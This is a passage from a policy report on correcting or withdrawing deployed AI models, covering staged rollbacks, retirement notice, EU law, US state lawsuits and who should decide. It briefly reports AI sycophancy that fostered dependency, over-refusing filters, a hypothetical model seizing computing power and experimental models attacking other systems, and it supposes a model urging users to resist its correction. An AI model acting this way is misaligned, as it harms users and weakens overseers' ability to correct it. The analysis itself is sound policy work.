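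Vetting also has drawbacks. Applicants have to prove their identity, and most have to let Anthropic retain their data. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Security work for clients requires separate approval. A freelance penetration tester who applies as an individual can get only the Defense tier, which doesn't cover penetration testing. These conditions make it harder for an attacker to pose as a professional, but they favour established firms over newcomers who may be just as honest.

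The Life Sciences Verification Program similarly offers biologists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser limits on biology. Neither program is much help to the developer of the web calculator, who had no sensitive work to verify and needed a more accurate filter.

Other restrictions have no such route. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* that developers were complaining that the tool turned down commissioned work. That rule concerns copying rather than safety, but the developers said it made no exemption for people hired by a client.

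## Rollback and withdrawal in stages: practice and proposals

Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden restriction visible within two days of the model's release, but did not narrow the model's biology filter until August. How quickly a company can correct a model, or undo a correction that went too far, depends largely on what it prepared beforehand.

### From one function to the whole model

The main steps, from mildest to most severe, are:

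| Step | Example | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Limit one function | Block answers that resemble malware, or stop the model browsing the web | Help with one kind of task |
| Limit some users | Ban an account, or keep the model only for vetted customers | Everything, for the people excluded |
| Fall back to another model | Send flagged requests to a weaker model | The better model's answers to those requests |
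| Return to an earlier version | Undo an update for everyone | The update's improvements as well as its faults |
| Withdraw the model | Remove it from an app, an API or both | The model itself |

The order of the stages is approximate, because a company that keeps a popular model only for a few vetted customers has withdrawn it from almost everyone.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is the main early proposal for steps like these. It lists 20 measures in five groups: limits on users, frequency of use, functions and permitted uses, and shutdown. A company can combine them to suit the danger. A cap on prompts per hour would slow a disinformation campaign, which depends on volume, but would do little to stop someone who needs one answer about a pathogen. Filtering the model's answers would work better in that case.

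In one of their scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users find that the model can run long tasks by itself. Start-ups build products that rely on this ability, but a political group also uses it to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and raises it again some months later. Everyone keeps access to the model, but the start-ups lose the use of those products until the limit is raised.

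### Preparing for users' dependence

O'Brien and colleagues expected corrections to become harder as more people came to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, both before many other products relied on them. A company that finds a fault after a year may by then have customers in health care or energy supply.

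Under the proposal, the company and each safety-critical customer agree in advance on a backup, which could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and write it into the contract. In an emergency, the company contacts these customers first. The contract also has to permit the correction, because a company that has guaranteed near-constant service is under pressure to restore a dangerous model early. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend emergency exceptions to this guarantee, along with refunds or credits for customers.

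Customers may not prepare for a model's withdrawal. Kim found that only 3% of changes away from retired models were in code that already had a layer for switching between models. Of those changes, 70% came after the shutdown date, about the same share as in applications without such a layer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a contract cannot ensure that a customer's backup is good enough.

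They also worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model for fear of losing customers to less cautious rivals. Few of the applications Kim studied changed provider, so that fear may be exaggerated for announced retirements. A sudden shutdown, however, could drive more customers away.

The proposal deals with catastrophic risks, and the dependent users it covers are mostly businesses and essential services. A backup can keep an emergency service running, but it does much less for someone who is attached to a particular chatbot and doesn't want a substitute.

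### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Later proposals focus more on what happens before and after an emergency. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises companies to release models gradually and watch for misuse, so that fewer people are affected if something goes wrong. NVIDIA's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows for rolling back or discontinuing a model and recommends regular emergency drills. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks written plans for AI incidents third in cost-effectiveness among its proposals. Such plans could include returning to a saved copy of the model known to be safe.

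*Beyond Training* (2026) proposes that providers document four procedures: slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a version on a dated schedule with notice, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. One plan would then cover both routine retirement and emergency shutdown, whereas companies usually publish detailed rules only for routine retirement.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that switching off an AI system does not return an organisation to its earlier state, because staff may have lost skills and procedures may still use the system's categories. Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawal that includes preserving records of the system's decisions, reviewing what went wrong, repairing harm and naming who remains responsible. The best-documented example is a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud. The tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and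 by 2021 the government had compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims. Evidence of lost skills is weaker. Frimpong's other main example is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, but nobody has documented its later effect on recruiters' judgement.

Nobody has established which corrections work best either. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified the responses, including restrictions and withdrawals, reported in 6,893 incident records. It used one news article per record and did not check whether organisations had carried out the responses or whether the responses had reduced harm.

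### Notice periods and old versions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules for retiring models from their APIs. The table combines Kim's comparison with the companies' own statements.

| Company | Minimum notice | Dates published in advance | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | Shutdown date, once announced | Paid dedicated access in some cases |
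| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | A "not sooner than" date for active models | Weights kept for at least the company's lifetime |
| Google | Two weeks for previews | An "earliest" date for generally available Gemini models | No promise listed by Kim |

OpenAI's promise of six months' notice is the longest firm one, but in the August 2026 version of its *Deprecations*, it promised only "as much notice as reasonably possible" for urgent safety or compliance cases. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o's remaining snapshots. That would fit its rule for specialised variants, but its examples of those are chat, coding and research versions, not ordinary snapshots like these. In October, a user complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

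Longer notice seems to help. Kim's estimate implies that doubling the notice period lowers the odds of a late move, meaning one made after the shutdown, by about 60%. Of the moves away from retired Anthropic models, 89% were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants, only 13% were late. But that change required developers to rewrite code, which may have made them plan ahead. One OpenAI model had six months' notice, and 97% of the moves were still late.

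Only 9% of late repairs came within a week of the shutdown, and only 27% within a month. Some developers learned of a retirement only when their requests failed. Kim points out that an email to whoever created the account may reach a contractor who has left, and recommends putting warnings in the API's responses, where the running software can detect them.

A shutdown date that may move could be less effective than a firm one. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers moved away at a nearly constant rate before and after both dates. By contrast, three Anthropic shutdowns each brought about 25 times the usual number of repairs in the following week. Kim can't tell whether Google's date had less effect or fewer of the applications depended on that model.

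Notice in apps has been less regular. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o, but let business and education customers keep it in custom GPTs until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer. OpenAI had presented GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as addressing what GPT-4o's users missed, but it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Even users who switched promptly might therefore have had to switch again soon afterwards.

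Snapshots give developers more control, though not all providers explain them well. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers' public documents. All nine offered version names, but only five documented a fixed version developers could select, and only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently used. Seven of the providers had a comparable chatbot, and none of them disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was running. ChatGPT users who want "the old version" back therefore may not know which version they had.

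Other companies sometimes keep offering a model after its maker retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed it until September, 143 days later. Such delays give some customers more time to move, but a withdrawal for safety reasons would have to cover every service that runs the model.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models and to write a report on each one it retires. It also interviews models about their retirement, partly because it is uncertain about their moral status. Preserving the weights does not give users access to a retired model, nor does it preserve the whole service, which also depends on instructions, filters and stored memory.

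Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the full process described in Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company exempted it from the usual complete shutdown, partly because of its popularity. The Decoder reports that Anthropic made no such promise for later models, because operating costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers.

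### Character.AI's four-week withdrawal

Character.AI, whose users talk to artificial characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18 by 25 November. Several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these users to two hours of chat a day and then lower the limit. Teenagers would still be able to create videos and stories with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists 25 November as the date the ban took effect.

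The company went slowly because a sudden end could also hurt people. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, the company consulted experts on teenagers' online safety. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, still feared that some children might harm themselves when they lost access, and asked the state to warn the public.

Under the first limit, a teenager who chatted for six hours a day lost two-thirds of that time at once, while one who chatted for an hour lost nothing until the limit fell further. The heaviest users, who may have been most at risk of distress, therefore had the least gradual withdrawal. A limit based on each person's recent use would have been gentler on them but would have exposed them to the chatbot for longer.

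The plan also depended on identifying teenagers correctly. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported praise from child-safety advocates and questions about the age checks. Errors in those checks could remove the function for adults and leave it available to children.

Character.AI offered the teenagers something else to do and gave them 27 days, nearly twice as long as ChatGPT users had before losing GPT-4o. But the company set the end date at the start, which left little room to slow down if the teenagers became distressed. There appear to be no published figures on how they coped at each step or how many moved to another chatbot.

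### A staged procedure for a safety fix

Suppose a provider has trained a new version of a model to handle conversations about suicide more carefully. It first runs both versions on past requests, including ordinary ones, and counts the negative flips. OpenAI similarly advises developers to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. This test is limited in long conversations because the user's later messages were replies to the old version. The provider can compare the next answer but not how the whole conversation would have gone.

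The provider can then test the new version on live requests without showing anyone the results. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) calls this shadow deployment and makes it the fourth of seven stages in a procedure whose main example is robots and similar systems. The first three stages are registering the new version, checking its compatibility and testing it in isolation. The last three are activating it under set conditions, monitoring it, and rolling it back if necessary.

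The next stage is release to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, chosen at random. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would sometimes also let volunteers try a model before launch. Volunteers may notice faults that automated tests miss, but they probably differ from typical users, so they can't replace a random group. Each user should stay on one version, because switching would be confusing and would make the versions harder to compare.

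The provider then compares the groups and decides whether to widen the release or stop. Before seeing the results, it should set limits for that decision, such as the largest acceptable rise in false refusals and the smallest acceptable improvement in how the model handles dangerous conversations. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made the model flatter users, passed through most of these stages because none of the tests measured flattery.

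Finally, the provider keeps the old version available until a stated, firm end date, so that people can move their work or go back if the new version doesn't work for them. Meanwhile, it can put a filter or router around the old version to reduce the danger, though this may remove some of what users wanted to keep.

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when companies should disclose a change to a model. A change to a filter, router or system prompt would require a logged notice within a fixed period. Measurable drift in the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation, and a large shift in ability or refusals would require a full new safety evaluation. Their thresholds are illustrative, and they warn that companies might learn to pass the chosen tests while the model changes in ways those tests don't measure.

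### Why early results favour undoing a fix

A small release can reveal a common cost within hours but may miss a rare benefit for months. Suppose a safety fix raises false refusals from 4% to 6% of legitimate requests. The number of requests needed in each group to detect the rise is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is 0.04 and p₂ is 0.06. The value z₁ = 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate has not changed, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The first term is about 7.85, so

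n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860.

At that size, the provider would expect about 74 false refusals from the old version and 112 from the new one.

The calculation treats every request as independent, but requests from the same person tend to be alike. With ten requests from each user and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 3,500. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant difference would also raise the false alarm rate above the intended 5%.

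Now suppose the old version causes a serious harm once in 100,000 conversations. The chance of seeing no case in n conversations is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000.

With 10,000 conversations a day on each version, the provider would have enough data on refusals in under five hours but would need 30 days to be fairly sure of seeing at least one harm.

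One case would show that the harm exists, not that the fix prevents it. If the fix halves the rate to one in 200,000, the first formula gives

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.00001 + 0.000005) / 0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million

conversations in each group, or about 470 days at the same pace.

Assuming one legitimate request per conversation, the provider would expect 400 false refusals from the old version and 600 from the new one after the first day. There would be an 86% chance of no serious harm in either group, in which case a manager would see 200 extra refusals and no sign of a benefit, even though the fix was working as intended. Over ten million conversations, the fix would prevent about 50 serious harms and cause 200,000 extra false refusals. Complaints also underrepresent the benefit, because people notice a refusal but rarely know that a fix has protected them.

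The provider can get earlier evidence by testing both versions on the kinds of conversations in which harm is most likely. If the old version gives dangerous answers in 20% of a set of difficult test conversations and the new one in 10%, then by the formula the provider needs only about 200 conversations per version. OpenAI's clinicians compared models in this way in October 2025. The result is useful only if the test conversations resemble the real dangerous ones, and a provider can't be sure of that for a harm it has seen only a few times.

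### When to act first and restore later

Staging a safety fix delays its protection. Suppose a provider gives the fix to 1% of users for two days, then 10% for two days, then half for two days, and finally everyone. The unprotected shares add up to

2 × (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50) = 4.78,

so the delay allows almost as much harm as leaving everyone unprotected for five days. If the old version causes one death a year, the expected cost of the delay is about 0.013 deaths. If it causes one a week, the cost is about 0.7, which is hard to justify for better data on false refusals.

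Some harms also happen too fast for a careful comparison. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They recommend automatic corrections where people would react too slowly, since a user who is blocked after the model has explained how to design a pathogen still has the explanation.

In such cases a provider should restrict access first and restore it in stages. It can cut off everyone except customers whose safety depends on the model, then readmit vetted users and finally the public as tests succeed. Even keeping access for those first customers may be unsafe. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company decides against keeping a model available to trusted customers because attackers could break into their accounts. It withdraws the model completely and moves essential services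 to weaker systems or human staff.

Undoing a safety fix brings back the danger that prompted it, just as restoring GPT-4o in August 2025 brought back its known weaknesses. The danger may be worse than before, because publicity about the fix can show attackers what to try. If users complain about false refusals on one subject, loosening the filter for that subject or exempting verified users carries less risk than a full rollback.

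Going back to an older model helps only if that model lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues describe a company whose model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. The company shuts the model down and does not replace it with an earlier one until it has tested whether the earlier models can do the same.

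## Who should decide

The company that runs a model nearly always decides whether to change or withdraw it. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to restore GPT-4o in August 2025 or to retire it six months later. Its contracts restricted it only a little, since it promises API customers notice except when a safety problem is urgent. Companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they test models and when they would hold one back, but they write the frameworks themselves and can revise them.

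Public authorities have forced companies to act at least twice, through Italy's 2023 order to Replika's maker and the US government's June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both companies did more than the orders required. Replika's maker changed the app worldwide, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, so American users also lost Fable 5 even though the order was about foreigners.

### What EU law offers regulators and consumers

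The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a standing power to intervene with general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission ask a provider to meet its basic legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before asking a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a danger on the scale of the whole EU. The only condition stated for a withdrawal is that it be "necessary and appropriate".

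*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a request for changes as the last of three steps. The Commission's AI Office first demands documents. If those don't settle the matter, it evaluates the model, possibly with independent experts and access to the source code, and then asks for changes. The Office can also open talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks binding and close the case. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for all others.

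People who rely on the model have no part in this procedure. Article 93 sets no notice period for them and doesn't require a replacement. The Commission could take their reliance into account when judging what is "appropriate", but the article doesn't oblige it to. The Commission can ask for a model's removal, but Article 93 gives it no way to make a company restore one or loosen a filter that blocks too much.

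The Digital Content Directive, which the EU (2019) adopted before chatbots were common, gives consumers a separate protection. Its Article 19 covers changes to a digital service supplied over time, such as a subscription. The contract has to allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the company has to inform consumers clearly and charge them nothing extra. If the change does more than minor harm to a consumer's use of the service, the company also has to give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer may cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. Under this rule, a European subscriber would have had until 15 March to cancel after GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

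Article 19 lets consumers cancel but gives them no say in the change itself, so cancelling would not have brought GPT-4o back. Consumers also lose the right to cancel if the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the legal standard of quality. This gives companies some reason to keep an old version running, unless that version is so unsafe that it fails the standard.

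Article 19 might not cover a safety fix. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a legal study of the directive, separates changes that bring a service up to standard, or keep it there, from changes a company makes at its own discretion. Article 19 governs only discretionary changes. If GPT-4o's answers to suicidal users fell below the standard, OpenAI could argue that it had a duty to correct them, and subscribers would then have no right to cancel under Article 19. OpenAI gave low use as its reason, which sounds discretionary. In Europe a company may therefore gain by calling a change a safety fix, but in American courts the same label could look like an admission that the product was defective.

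### What American states have asked courts to do

Kentucky sued Character.AI in 2026 in the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix note that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

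In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's office seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, damages, and orders against collecting young children's data without parental consent and against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. None of these remedies specifies a model that OpenAI would have to change or withdraw. Florida cites GPT-4o as an example of carelessness, alleging that Altman personally pushed its release without enough safety review. By the time Florida sued, OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT, so an order to withdraw it would have had little effect.

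Florida's reasoning goes further than its list of remedies. The state argues that the dangers outweigh "any benefits of having an available AI chatbot", and asks the court to declare the sale and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community as a whole. Taken literally, that could justify removing the whole product. But Florida also argues that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features "while still producing a generative AI chatbot", which suggests a redesign. It also asks for a general order against the practices it describes. A judge who granted one would have to decide how much of ChatGPT's behaviour it covered.

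In the eight later suits, the states ask more directly for changes to the product. Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, reports that they want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with penalties, damages and the deletion of data. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that some of them want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Neither report mentions a demand to withdraw a particular model. California's later suit (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, 2026) concerns experimental models that attacked another company's systems during testing, not a model that customers were using.

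An order to change ChatGPT could still take away something users value. The eight states object that OpenAI designed it to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, qualities that many of GPT-4o's defenders liked. Those users are not parties to the suits. The states represent people who were harmed, and OpenAI represents its own interests, so they could agree to make the chatbot colder without hearing from users who would miss its warmth.

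The eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI could realistically end in a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, and then urged its competitors to do the same (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). OpenAI has also said that it wants policies for the entire industry and "not just one company". Lawsuits can also change products before a judge rules. By May, some chatbot companies had begun changing their policies in case states investigated them, and in June a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on many subjects (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

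### The case for leaving it to the provider

The provider has the best information and can act fastest. It can see how often a filter blocks a request, compare unreleased versions, and trace a fault to one part of an update. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o, and no regulator or court could have acted that quickly. If courts hold the provider liable for its mistakes, it also has a financial reason to use its information well.

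OpenAI had the data but still made the mistake of releasing the flattering update, because it trusted favourable numbers over the doubts of its expert testers.

Liability also gives companies more reason to restrict a model than to keep it useful. The family of someone who died can sue for wrongful death, but a novelist who lost a writing partner, or a biologist whose questions now go to a weaker model, has little to sue for. A company that feared only lawsuits would restrict too much, but sales give it a reason to restrict less. Wu cites estimates that ChatGPT's revenue from mobile apps rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o and reached $20.3 million for that month, a record at the time. Under Florida's maximum penalty, a thousand violations would cost $10 million, about half of that month's mobile revenue, and a hundred thousand would cost $1 billion, so the penalty's effect would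 depend on how a court counts violations.

These two pressures don't necessarily cancel out. A company may be too strict on subjects that earn it little, such as virology, and too lenient about a model's warm manner that keeps people subscribed. The case for letting the provider decide is therefore strongest in an emergency, when speed matters most. It is weaker in the months afterwards, when the company has time to explain its decisions and others have time to check them.

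### The case for leaving it to the user

Many GPT-4o users thought they should be able to choose which model they used. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote in a post that Lai collected. The argument rests on the premises that the person who talks to a chatbot runs most of the risk, and that an adult usually knows better than a company what a conversation is worth. People are allowed to climb mountains and drink alcohol for the same reasons, and some who kept GPT-4o for their writing ran very little risk.

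Sometimes the risk falls on people other than the user. In the Connecticut case, the mother whose son killed her did not choose the model he used. Biology and cybersecurity filters protect third parties almost exclusively, so users have no claim under this argument to have them removed.

The argument is also weakest for the users in most danger. Someone who is becoming delusional may value a model because it agrees with the delusion, and cannot easily tell agreement from understanding. One part of the legal test Florida relies on is whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury. An ordinary user could hardly have known how often a model gave dangerous answers late in a long conversation, because OpenAI did not publish the rate. A plain warning would help. A user who had read that GPT-4o gave more undesired answers in a crisis than its successor, and kept it anyway, would have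 accepted the risk knowingly, as few did in 2025.

Even that user might be unable to weigh a warning during a crisis a year later. One answer is to let people decide in advance, while they are well. A subscriber could keep the older model for everyday conversation and agree that another model will take over if they talk about suicide. OpenAI's router did something similar in September 2025, but without asking users, and it also diverted messages that had nothing to do with a crisis.

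If a risk is the user's own, others have less reason to forbid it, but that doesn't oblige a company to keep supplying the model. Running an old model takes money and staff time. Users have a much stronger claim to fair notice and an honest reason than to permanent service.

### The case for an outside body

Providers earn money when people use a model and may avoid trouble by saying little about its faults. OpenAI never published GPT-4o's rate of undesired answers, and Anthropic never published the error rate of its hidden restriction on Fable 5. An outside body with the EU's powers could demand both figures and test a provider's claims on the model itself.

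Its main weakness is capacity. Christoph says the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller. A report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests it would also be slow. It opened cases within months of gaining its powers over them in 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A six-month evaluation would have lasted as long as the whole period between GPT-4o's restoration and its retirement.

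Outside bodies may lean towards restriction even though they have no financial stake. If an official leaves a model in service and someone dies, there may be an inquiry, but if the official has it withdrawn, a million people may each lose a useful tool and few of them will know whom to blame. More staff would not change these incentives. After the US government's order, Fable 5 returned with a filter that interrupted more harmless programming, and no outside body had the job of checking whether the filter was too strict.

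### Dividing authority by who bears the harm

The three arguments fit different harms, so the decision could depend on who would suffer from a mistake. One version would look like this:

| Who bears most of the harm | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An adult user | A model that flatters or encourages reliance | The user, after a clear warning |
| A child | Open-ended chat with an artificial companion | Parents, within limits set by law |
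| People outside the conversation | Help with a pathogen or a cyberattack | The provider at once, then an outside body |
| A business and its customers | An update that breaks an age check | The business, under its contract, unless others are in danger |

This approach assumes that people weigh a harm most carefully when it would fall on them, and that someone can sort the harms beforehand. The second assumption is the doubtful one. The man in Connecticut would have belonged in the first row until his delusions put his mother in danger. A suicide devastates a family even though the user made the choice. The age checks used to separate children from adults sometimes fail. A model also can't confirm that a person who describes a plan is only writing a novel.

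Whether each user can decide for themselves also depends on how the fix works. A provider can set a filter or router differently for each user, so one adult can choose a looser setting while another keeps the default. But it can't retrain a model separately for every user. If a fix requires retraining or retiring the model, somebody has to decide for everyone, unless the company keeps two versions running.

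Divided authority still seems the best of the four options, because it gives each decision to someone with a reason to get it right and limits the cases in which one party's bias decides the outcome. It works well for matters of style, where a wrong choice usually does little harm and the user can reverse it. For dangers to others, the provider should be free to act first but should have to publish its reason and evidence soon afterwards, so that an outside body can confirm, narrow or lift the fix. The Commission would need new powers to do this, since Article 93 doesn't let it order a provider to undo a fix. Warmth that comforts most users and endangers a few remains the hardest case. Protecting people in crisis by default, while letting users make an informed choice to change the rest, would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

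### Whether attachment should count against a model

People who love a model will defend it. In November 2025, the OpenAI researcher Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and took the campaign to save it as a sign of danger. He later deleted the remark. Wu confirms that Roon worked at OpenAI by citing a public letter from July 2026 whose signatories had to prove where they worked. The remark was his personal view, not a company announcement, but it came from someone inside the company three months before OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

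Roon argues that a model with passionate defenders is more likely to be unsafe, because flattering users wins defenders. Roon also argues that these defenders make the model harder to remove if it does turn out to be unsafe.

A user campaign to defend a model is only weak evidence that the model is unsafe. Suppose that 20 of 100 popular models are unsafe, and that users would campaign for 60% of the unsafe ones and 40% of the safe ones. There would then be campaigns for 12 unsafe models and 32 safe ones, so a campaign raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to 27%. Now suppose that 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones fail a test of crisis conversations. Sixteen unsafe models and eight safe ones would fail, so a failure raises the chance to 67%. These percentages are invented, but a company that can run such a test has little need to infer danger from users' attachment to a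 model.

The gap between 60% and 40% could also be smaller, because people had ordinary reasons to defend GPT-4o. Attachment was clearly a more common theme than work in the posts Lai studied, but people would also have complained about losing a safe and useful model that supported their routines.

The claim about control has better evidence, because attachment helped to keep GPT-4o in service, with its known faults, for six months after the protests of August 2025. Suppose two models have passed the same tests, and each has a one in ten chance of a serious undiscovered fault. If a fault were found, the company could remove the first model within a month, but protests would delay removal of the second to six months. The expected exposure is then 0.1 months for the first model and 0.6 for the second, even if everyone defending the second has good reasons.

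Whether a company loses control of a model to its devoted users depends on how it responds to their protests. In February 2026 OpenAI faced a larger protest and kept to its date for withdrawing the model. A company can have devoted users and still keep control if it says in advance what would make it withdraw a model, and then does so.

If users' attachment to a model counted against it, their complaints would also become less informative. People who depended on GPT-4o for accessibility or for a business would weaken the case for keeping it by speaking up, so they would do better to stay silent. And the company could dismiss complaints about any unpopular fix as a symptom of the problem it had fixed.

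Users' attachment should count when the company deliberately produced it. The eight states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to build dependency. If that is true, the proof will be in design documents, training rewards and internal messages, and it will count against the company more than against the people who became attached. It would strengthen the case for changing the model, and for doing so gently, because the company would have helped create the dependence that makes the change painful. A model that urged its users to campaign for it would be a different problem, because it would be working directly against the company's ability to correct it.

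### Influence short of a veto

People outside the company can improve these decisions without having a veto, because users and clinicians each know things the provider may not. A veto could let users keep a dangerous model in service, or let clinicians remove one that helps most people.

Users know what they would lose, and Wu argues that companies should take their experience into account when evaluating models and deciding when to retire them. Campaigners are a poor sample of these users, and so is the general public. If 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o each day, even a random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT users would include only about one of them. Before announcing a decision, a company would do better to choose a panel at random from the model's users and ask what they use it for, which replacements they have tried and what went wrong. It could then publish the panel's findings and its own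 reply. Lai's review of earlier research suggests that this might also reduce conflict, because protest is more likely when a platform decides alone, gives people no real way to be heard, and is hard to leave.

Clinicians are well placed to judge which answers are dangerous to someone in crisis. OpenAI already uses them to rate ChatGPT's replies, but has published only summary results. Publishing the individual ratings, including the disagreements, would let others check its conclusions. Clinicians and other expert testers could also have the right to delay a release. If a set share of them raised a serious concern, the company would have to wait a week and answer it in writing. A week's delay would have done little harm in April 2025, since the previous version of GPT-4o was still running. This right should not apply to urgent safety fixes, because delaying them leaves people at risk. Clinicians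 have no special knowledge of how much it matters to a novelist to lose the model as a co-writer, so their ratings should inform the decision about whether a fix is worth that loss, but not settle it.

Business customers can find failures that a provider's own tests miss, because they know which answers their products depend on. A provider could give them early access to a new version, collect reports of tasks that no longer work, and say before the change which ones it will fix. But business customers' interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. The maker of a companion app may want to keep a model because users become attached to it, even though that attachment worries clinicians, and the company has much more money at stake than any one user. Its test results deserve attention, but the size of its account is not evidence about whether the model is safe.

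## By what criteria: weighing prevented harm against lost use

Whoever decides on a safety fix has to compare losses as different as a death and an unanswered question. Eight criteria cover most of what matters in that comparison.

| Criterion | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility of the harm | A death is permanent, whereas people can often recover from bad advice. |
| Number of people exposed | A rare fault in a popular model can hurt more people than a common fault in an obscure one. |
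| Who bears the harm | Adults can accept a risk for themselves, but not for a child or a stranger. |
| Strength of the evidence | A controlled test supports a claim of harm better than an allegation or a post does. |
| How much the fix prevents | Even a terrible harm doesn't justify a fix that barely reduces it. |
| Availability of a substitute | Users lose less if another model does the same job. |
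| Cost of moving | A good substitute may still take months to adopt. |
| Whether a narrower fix exists | Nobody should bear a loss that a more precise fix would avoid. |

People tend to argue about how dangerous a model is without asking how much a particular fix would reduce the danger. In Weidener and colleagues' test, for example, Opus 4.6 already stopped every openly dangerous biology request, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that. A fix also prevents less harm than it seems if people take the refused request to another chatbot. If half of them get the same dangerous answer elsewhere, the benefit is half as large.

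### How regulators and AI companies state the test

Drug regulators face a similar choice when a medicine helps many patients and seriously harms a few. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its method in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). FDA reviewers consider the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks along with ways to manage them. For each, they record the evidence and what remains uncertain. They judge side effects by severity, likelihood and reversibility.

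The FDA accepts more risk from a drug for a serious disease with no good treatment than from a drug for a mild disease that already has several good treatments. It tolerates little risk in preventive medicines, because the people who take them may be healthy. It also looks for narrower solutions, such as a lower dose or approval only for the patients who benefit most. When new dangers emerge after approval, it can require stronger warnings or restrict how doctors use the drug, but it rarely withdraws a drug.

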